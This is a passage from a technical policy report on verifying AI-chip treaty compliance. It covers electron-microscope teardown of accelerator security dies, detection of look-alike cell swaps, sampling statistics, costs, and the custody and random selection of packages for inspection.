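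Under a treaty, an unexplained alarm could be taken as an accusation. Photographing the cell layer doesn't remove it, so both sides can examine a disputed cell again, with another SEM or with ptychography. They can also analyse the original images separately. The equipment for preparing and imaging chips costs millions of dollars, but Walendy, e7p and Becker note in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that ordinary computers are sufficient for the analysis. To keep a host from dismissing a real change as dirt, the parties should agree in advance to count hidden or damaged cells as unexamined, and to reject an examination with too many of them.

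### Cells that look alike

The three misses at 28 nanometres could have come from poor images or from the cells themselves. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (a hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip). They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they lined up 50 randomly chosen examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the noise. A person then checked the resulting pattern.

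They compared two patterns with the score

s = 1 − m/n

where n is the total number of vias in both cells and m is the number that have a partner in the same position. A score of 0 means that the patterns are identical. In one example, 12 of 16 vias matched, so the score was 0.25. When examining a chip, the software flags a cell if another type's pattern fits it better than the pattern of the type named in the layout.

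This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier one had missed:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced cells found, 2023 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, 2026 method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
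| Pairs with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The new method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore consider the two methods complementary. On each chip, at least one method found every replaced cell with fewer than 100 false alarms. But they could choose the better method for each chip only because they already knew which cells had been replaced. Inspectors would have to choose a method beforehand, or run both and check every alarm. They should use trial dies made by the same process as the security die to decide.

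The table's last row is more important. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, and in every library some pairs looked identical or nearly identical in the images. If a host swapped one cell in such a pair for the other, the inspector would still see what they expected from the layout. Random changes rarely involve these pairs, which is probably why the 2023 test gave such good results.

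The 65-nanometre library had no identical pairs of cells, but the new method would still have missed some exchanges between similar ones. Among the ten most similar pairs, it would have missed about half of the exchanged cells for two pairs and up to about a fifth for the other eight. At 90 nanometres, only the most similar pair caused serious difficulty.

A better microscope would reduce the noise, but it couldn't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues also doubt that photographing the lowest metal layer would help distinguish the most similar pairs, because their contacts are in the same places there too.

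### Leaving look-alike cells out of the design

The designer can prevent much of this problem by not using those cells. Most logic functions can be built in several ways, and design software accepts a list of cells to exclude. The foundry could still make an excluded cell, but the audited layout would not contain the cell it resembles, so inspectors could see the substitution.

Dorschel and colleagues measured the effect of excluding all five identical pairs from a small open-source processor core in the 28-nanometre library. The pairs involved nine types of cell in eight variants each. Excluding them increased the area by 0.013%, worsened the timing by 0.047% and raised the power consumption by 0.022%. The core was designed to run at only 50 megahertz, and the effects might be larger on a faster chip. Still, they are small enough that an agreement could reasonably require the exclusion.

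The rule should also cover pairs of cells that are merely similar. In the 65-nanometre library, a rule against identical patterns would exclude nothing, even though the comparison would often miss some swaps. Several of the most similar pairs in that library include a very common type of cell, so excluding them could burden the design more than the 28-nanometre figures suggest.

The parties can make the list before manufacturing anything, because the comparison needs only the via positions, which are in the foundry's design files. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to create libraries in which no two types share a via pattern.

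However, their study assumes an attacker who can only substitute cells from the foundry's own library, such as an employee with access to the files. They concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of the foundry. A host state might have that control, and could have the foundry make cells that are not in any library. As with infrared imaging, inspectors should therefore combine the images with the die's self-test, which they have to run before opening the package. A cell that looks right but does something else should produce wrong answers in the test.

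### Wiring, doping and stored data

Even if every cell is correct, the host may have connected the cells differently from the layout. To check the upper wiring, inspectors have to photograph and remove the metal layers one at a time. Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) write in *SAMSEM* that preparing and imaging a chip this way can take weeks to months. Removing a layer destroys it, so a mistake can't be undone. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

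Software also makes more mistakes with wires than with cells. Gehrmann and colleagues adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to pick out wires, using images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips. They counted broken, wrongly joined, missing and falsely detected wires as errors. After training on seven of the chips, the model made 0.72 errors per 100 wires on new images of those chips and 5.53 on the other seven chips. The best earlier method they could reproduce made 22.25 errors per 100 wires on those other seven. When the new model was trained on all 14 chips, its error rate fell to 0.62 per 100 wires.

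Even at that rate, a layer with a million wires would contain about 6,200 errors, and each could raise a false alarm or hide a real change. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) attributes such difficulties to noise, uneven image quality and the complexity of the structures. An open security die would make training easier because its layout gives the correct answer for every training image. The parties could train a model on images of dies sacrificed from a supervised production run and publish the images for others to test.

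Ordinary SEM images, like infrared ones, don't show changes to a transistor's doping. Some SEM techniques do, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be extremely costly for a whole die because they need more careful preparation, longer imaging and more sacrificed samples. Inspectors could perhaps use them on a few critical circuits, such as the random number generator that creates the signing key.

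The layout also doesn't determine what the die's flash memory stores. Flash holds data as electric charge, so two dies with different firmware (the built-in program that runs the die) or different signing keys look the same in these images. Checking a sample of packages isn't enough, because the host can load different firmware into dies made from the same masks. Inspectors therefore have to check the firmware electrically in every package they rely on. The designers could make this easier by putting as much of the program as possible in read-only memory, whose contents are part of the layout.

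### Choosing an older manufacturing process

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from older manufacturing processes. Karadağ and colleagues found that published studies mainly cover the generations from 180 to 28 nanometres, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers examined chips of 22 nanometres or below with the fin-shaped transistors that followed, and none examined the newest type of transistor. They conclude that current generations can't be properly verified. Government and commercial laboratories may be able to do more, but rival states would struggle to rely on methods that neither can examine openly.

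An older process doesn't necessarily make imaging faster. If the features are twice as wide, the same circuit takes up about four times the area, but the pixels can be twice as wide too, so the number of pixels stays the same. In the 2023 test, a million cells took about 75 hours to image at 90 nanometres and 25 hours at 28. The advantage of the 90-nanometre chip was accuracy. Its vias stood out clearly enough for simple software to find them, while the 28-nanometre images needed a slower method that took 20 hours to extract the vias.

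The 28-nanometre cells were also easier to tell apart. The average similarity score between different cells was 0.65 at 90 nanometres, 0.63 at 65 and 40, and only 0.5 at 28. Dorschel and colleagues expect similarity to increase in newer generations, where tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns. However, they tested only one library for each generation, and the 65-nanometre library had more pairs of highly similar cells than the 40-nanometre one. The parties should therefore test the library used in the die and not rely on its generation alone.

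These results favour 90 nanometres over 65 for the security die. A 130-nanometre process could be better still, because its open design kits would let both sides inspect every cell's pattern and its larger gates would be easier to count in infrared. Dorschel and colleagues did not include a 130-nanometre library, so the parties would have to run the same comparison on one before settling the design.

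## How many packages to open, and who chooses them

Opening a package destroys the accelerator, so inspectors must judge thousands of unopened packages by the few they open. What they can conclude depends on how many they open and how many the host has altered. It also depends on who chooses the packages, because a host that knew in advance which ones would be opened could put genuine security dies in those and substitutes in the rest.

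### The chance of drawing a substitute

Suppose that the host has N packages, that r of them contain a substituted security die, and that inspectors open n packages chosen at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n packages from N, and C(N − r, n) of those choices avoid every substitute. The probability of drawing at least one substitute is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − r, n)/C(N, n)

A simpler formula gives almost the same answer. Each substitute has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. Treating the r escapes as independent gives

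P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^r

If inspectors open 300 of 10,000 packages, they have a 95% chance of drawing a substitute when there are 100, a 26% chance when there are ten, and a 3% chance when there is only one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, also uses an approximation to set its sample sizes. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact formula requires the same number of samples or up to three fewer. For a 95% chance of catching 100 substitutes among 10,000 packages, the approximation above requires 296 packages and the exact formula 294. Each sample is an expensive accelerator, so the saving is worthwhile.

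If the host substitutes a fixed share of its packages, the number inspectors need to open hardly depends on the size of the fleet. With 1% substituted, opening about 300 packages gives 95% confidence of finding at least one substitute, whether the fleet has 10,000 packages or a million. But if the host needs only ten substitutes, the sample has to grow with the fleet, from about 2,600 packages out of 10,000 to about 26,000 out of 100,000.

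If inspectors open 300 of the 10,000 packages and find no substitutes, they can be fairly confident that there are fewer than 98, because with 98 or more they would have had at least a 95% chance of drawing one. They can't conclude that there are none. The same limit applies to plant-health inspections, where sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent", according to guidance from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization. According to the same guidance, inspectors commonly use 99% confidence for plants that people will grow, but 80 to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

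### How many substitutes would matter

Before the parties can choose a sample size, they have to agree on how many substitutes would be serious. Krieger and Burr explain that the IAEA plans for the case where enough items are defective for someone to acquire a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. The equivalent for accelerators is the number a host would need for a forbidden project.

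*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates how many chips inspectors would need to sample to detect an AI training run, using Nvidia's H100 accelerator. A training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the host had 100,000, inspecting 60 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a chip from that run. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need only ten H100s for a year, so inspectors would have to examine 24,300. In these inspections, inspectors read a chip's logs and leave it working, but the same reasoning applies to teardown. If a host had to alter 4,030 packages out of 100,000, opening 75 would give a 95% chance of finding one.

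Sampling is of little use against a host that needs only one compromised accelerator to extract a powerful model. Inspectors would have to open 9,500 packages out of 10,000 for a 95% chance of finding it, so they need a check that works on every unit.

The sampling rate in the flexHEG proposal is also low unless the batch of compromised devices is large. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one finished device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. (Their footnote gives the right formula but mislabels it as the probability of sampling none.) With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. If only imaging would reveal the alteration and inspectors image a tenth of the sampled devices, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 compromised devices is also about 10%.

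### When a teardown misses the alteration

So far, the formulas assume that inspectors recognise every substitute they open. If they recognise each one with probability p, the chance of catching the host becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − pn/N)^r

For 300 packages out of 10,000, this gives:

| Substitutes | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 24% | 14% | 3% |
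| 100 | 95% | 94% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

When many packages contain substitute dies, moderate unreliability in the teardown adds little work for inspectors. If a teardown detects a substitute only half the time (p = 0.5), they can compensate by opening twice as many packages.

This holds only if inspectors miss each substitute independently, as when dust covers the altered cell on one die. A host would more likely make all its substitutes from one altered mask, and then inspectors who can't see the alteration on one die can't see it on any. The host could, for example, swap one cell for another that looks the same under an electron microscope. If there is a 10% chance that the alteration is invisible to the method, confidence can't exceed 90%, even if inspectors open every package. With 100 substitutes and 300 opened packages, it would be 86%.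 Leaving look-alike cells out of the design would then help more than opening more packages.

### The cost of opening 300 packages

Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. At that price, 300 packages would cost $16.5 million, or 3% of the fleet's $550 million value. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026) dates the estimate to 22 May, and the price may have risen since. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that higher costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal year 2028.

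Older accelerators are cheaper. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the accelerators in a rack of B300s, the previous generation, at about $2.5 million. With 72 packages in a rack, that is roughly $35,000 each, or $10.4 million for 300. These figures exclude the cost of any damage to the circuit board when inspectors remove a package.

The loss would be much greater for a host that can't legally buy replacements. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers in China ask five to six times the US price. If each accelerator carried the same markup, replacing 300 B300s would cost $52 million to $63 million.

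There seems to be no published labour cost for such a teardown, but the microscope time is easier to estimate. A 20-square-millimetre security die made with a 65-nanometre process needs about ten days on an electron microscope, so 300 dies would take one microscope more than eight years, or 20 microscopes five months. A person would need another 325 hours to check the false alarms, at a minute each. Every $10,000 of labour and microscope time per package would add $3 million to the total cost.

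Baker and colleagues suggest ways to work faster, at "significant expense". Laboratories could use microscopes with several beams, examine several dies at once, or take a different layer from each of several identical chips. The last option weakens the sample, because inspectors who divide 300 dies among ten layers examine each layer on only 30 dies. If the host has altered one layer in 100 packages, the chance of catching it falls from 95% to 26%.

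Destructive testing is also far from routine in AI governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies, the highest of which aims for "treaty-grade" confirmation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this level includes destructive testing of hardware samples and that its proposers consider the level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

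### Testing every package, scanning some and opening a few

Nuclear inspectors reduce the cost of sampling by using several kinds of measurement. They make quick measurements on many items to find any that are missing or empty, and slower, more sensitive ones on fewer items to find small losses. Inspectors could do the same with 10,000 accelerators by testing all of them electrically, scanning 1,000 with X-ray CT and opening 300:

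| What the host has done | Electrical tests on all 10,000 | CT on 1,000 | Teardown of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a die from an unexamined batch, without the enrolled key | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Left the site empty and relayed challenges to a die elsewhere | Missed, unless inspectors isolate the board | Found | Found |
| Used blank silicon with the right bumps, and a relay | Missed, unless inspectors isolate the board | Missed | Found |
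| Altered the circuit before enrolment | Missed, unless the self-test exposes it | Missed | Found, unless the cells look alike |
| Added a bypass to the interposer | Missed | Found only if the wiring is coarse | Found only if inspectors also take the interposer apart |
| Copied the key into another die from the same masks | Missed | Missed | Missed |

"Found" in the last two columns applies only to packages in the sample. If there are ten substitutes, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 65% for CT and 26% for teardown. With 100 substitutes, the chance is over 99.9% for CT and 95% for teardown.

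A host that knows the plan will choose an alteration that only teardown can reveal, so the other two checks don't raise the 26% chance of catching ten such substitutes. Those two checks still make cheating harder, because they force the host to manufacture a working counterfeit. None of the three checks can detect the substitution in the last row, so inspectors have to prevent it at enrolment.

A country that removes only a little nuclear material from each item has to tamper with many items to collect enough for a bomb, so a small sample is likely to include one of them. This reasoning doesn't carry over to accelerators, because altering a few gates can free an accelerator from the agreement's limits as completely as removing its security die. Subtle changes don't require the host to alter more packages, so they don't justify opening a smaller sample.

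The scans and electrical tests look practical. A fine scan of each security die takes a little over six hours, so one CT scanner would need about 260 days for 1,000 packages. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so ten inspectors could cover the whole fleet, although isolating every board would take longer than the inspections Shavit had in mind. Some sampling is already entering security practice. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) asks organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware, but these tests check function without opening the package.

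If the agreement required an opening in the lid, inspectors could use infrared imaging for much of the checking that would otherwise require teardown. At half an hour per die, 20 machines costing about €5,000 each could photograph all 10,000 security dies in less than two weeks of continuous use. The images would reveal blank silicon or large additions to the circuit in any package. Inspectors would then need teardown mainly to find changes too small for infrared, such as one cell swapped for another.

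### Drawing the sample after assembly

Inspectors should choose packages only after the factory has sealed them. If they announced their choice before assembly, the host would know which packages to build honestly. Choosing from accelerators already running in data centres would let the inspection also cover anything the host did during shipping and installation.

Inspectors can draw only from listed packages, so the list must be complete. The host would submit the identifier and public key of every package before the parties draw the sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors visiting at random times and at short notice, and naming a random sample of chips by their identifiers. Aarne and Petrie say each customer should receive a random mix of devices, so that an attacker who compromised one batch couldn't buy up all of it.

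Neither the host nor the inspectors should control which packages are opened. A host that could influence the selection would steer it away from packages with substituted dies. Inspectors who picked packages themselves might fall into habits that the host could learn, and the host might suspect them of choosing the accelerators that hold its most valuable secrets.

Election auditors have argued about how to choose a random sample. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten) describes how many researchers preferred dice and other physical methods, which everyone can watch, to computer-generated numbers. Dice are slow for a large sample, since picking 300 packages out of 10,000 takes at least 1,200 rolls of a ten-sided die. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2024) sets out a procedure for choosing members of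 an internet standards committee so that the public can trust the result.

Two rival states could use a standard cryptographic method to choose the packages. Each side picks a long random number and gives the other a hash of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and a published program combines them to produce a list of 300 packages. As long as at least one side chose its number at random, neither could have predicted the list. The side that reveals second could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a violation.

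### Custody of the chosen packages

Once the host knows which packages inspectors will open, it has a strong reason to replace them. It should therefore hand them over immediately, and the agreement should count any package that the host claims to have lost or scrapped as a failed one. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 packages are substitutes and the host may withhold three of the 300 chosen. The sample contains three or fewer substitutes about 65% of the time, so the chance of catching the host falls from 95% to about 35%.

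Neither side can safely hold the packages alone until the teardown. The host could swap them, and inspectors could secretly study the compute die or plant evidence. A container with seals from both sides, under cameras that both can check, would address both risks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes moving chips to a neutral inspection site, after removing storage that might hold sensitive data. Checking the serial number on arrival also shows that the host hasn't secretly sold the chip.

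Accelerators are easier to identify than most objects in arms control because the security die can respond to a challenge. Inspectors could challenge the die at the handover and again in the laboratory, and compare the responses, the die's wiring delays and the voids in its solder. A swapped package would have to match on all three to go undetected.

### Choosing the inspection equipment at random

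Inspectors also have to trust their instruments. A rigged scanner could make a substituted package look genuine, while the host may fear that the inspectors' scanner secretly records its compute die. Each side would therefore want to be the last to examine the equipment in private.

Nuclear researchers have worked on the same conflict, because a detector that measures a warhead may hold secrets afterwards. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe a solution in which the host presents several identical copies of an instrument. Inspectors randomly choose one to measure the warhead and another to take apart at their own facility, so they never need to open the one used on the warhead.

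*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) extends this into a longer procedure. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host checks every copy before the inspectors choose one. The remaining copies become spares under joint seal, and both sides test the chosen instrument before using it.

Dismantling one copy gives only moderate assurance. If the host rigs two of five copies, there is a 30% chance that inspectors use a rigged one and take apart an honest one (2/5 × 3/4). If inspectors take apart five of 20 copies, the chance that they use a rigged one and take apart only honest ones is at most about 8%, however many the host rigs.

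Twenty electron microscopes would be far too expensive, but inspectors could apply the method to the parts most worth rigging, such as the detector electronics and the computer that stores the images. MacArthur and colleagues recommend building instruments from modules for this reason, though they warn that very small modules are harder to keep track of. They call random selection useful but not a complete solution, since it works only if nobody alters either copy after the choice. According to the 2012 paper, guarding the copies can become cumbersome and expensive, and how to carry out random selection in practice is not well understood.

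### Changes after a clean sample

A clean sample is evidence about the fleet only on the day of the draw. The host could begin opening packages and replacing their security dies the next morning, and the laboratory results would not reveal it. Repeating the draw helps only partly. Three yearly samples of 300 packages would have about a 60% chance of catching at least one of ten substitutes if all ten were in place before the first draw.

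Inspectors need continuous evidence between draws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they were switched off, so the host would have to explain any gap long enough for tampering. If inspectors also had signed measurements of each package's wiring, they could open the packages whose measurements had changed as well as those drawn at random. They should count the two groups separately, because the sampling formulas apply only to the random draw.

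### The host's objections

A host could object to losing working hardware, and to letting a rival near the compute die. Few of the possible replies come from published proposals:

| Objection | Possible reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hardware | All parties share the cost of the opened packages | Inference |
| Lost hardware | Inspectors open fewer packages and photograph the rest in infrared | Inference |
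| Exposed design | Inspectors image only the security die | Documented: Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only a known security module, to save time |
| Exposed design | Both sides carry out the teardown together at a neutral site | Documented for non-destructive inspections, inference for teardown |
| Exposed design | The host destroys the compute die first | Inference |
| Exposed design | The instrument shows only whether the silicon matches | Documented for nuclear material, inference for chips |
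| Exposed design | Rivals may already have the design | Documented: Baker and colleagues cite reports of stolen AI chip designs |

Sharing the cost would satisfy a host that can buy replacements, but not one under export controls. That host might accept replacement accelerators from the other side, although it would then have to check those for tampering too.

Imaging only the security die is the simplest way to protect the design. After removing the lid, technicians from both sides could saw out the security die with the piece of interposer beneath it, and the host could keep everything else. But inspectors would then miss any bypass elsewhere in the interposer, because the host would keep that part.

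Destroying the compute die first would let inspectors keep the whole interposer. The die lies face down, so the host could grind it away from the back while inspectors watched, removing the transistors and stopping above the microbumps. This would also destroy any evidence in the compute die, such as a copy of the signing key or a circuit that bypasses the security die, so inspectors should finish their electrical tests and CT scans before the grinding starts. CT scans threaten the host's secrets less because they are too coarse to show the compute die's circuits.

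If even the interposer's wiring is secret, a computer that both sides trust could compare an image of the interposer with the host's declared wiring and show a green or red light. Nuclear researchers developed such displays to confirm facts about a warhead, such as whether it contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium, without revealing the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues caution that a row of lights may not give inspectors as much confidence as the data itself. For accelerators, the light can also show only that the interposer matches the declared wiring, so someone would still have to check that wiring for a path around the security die.
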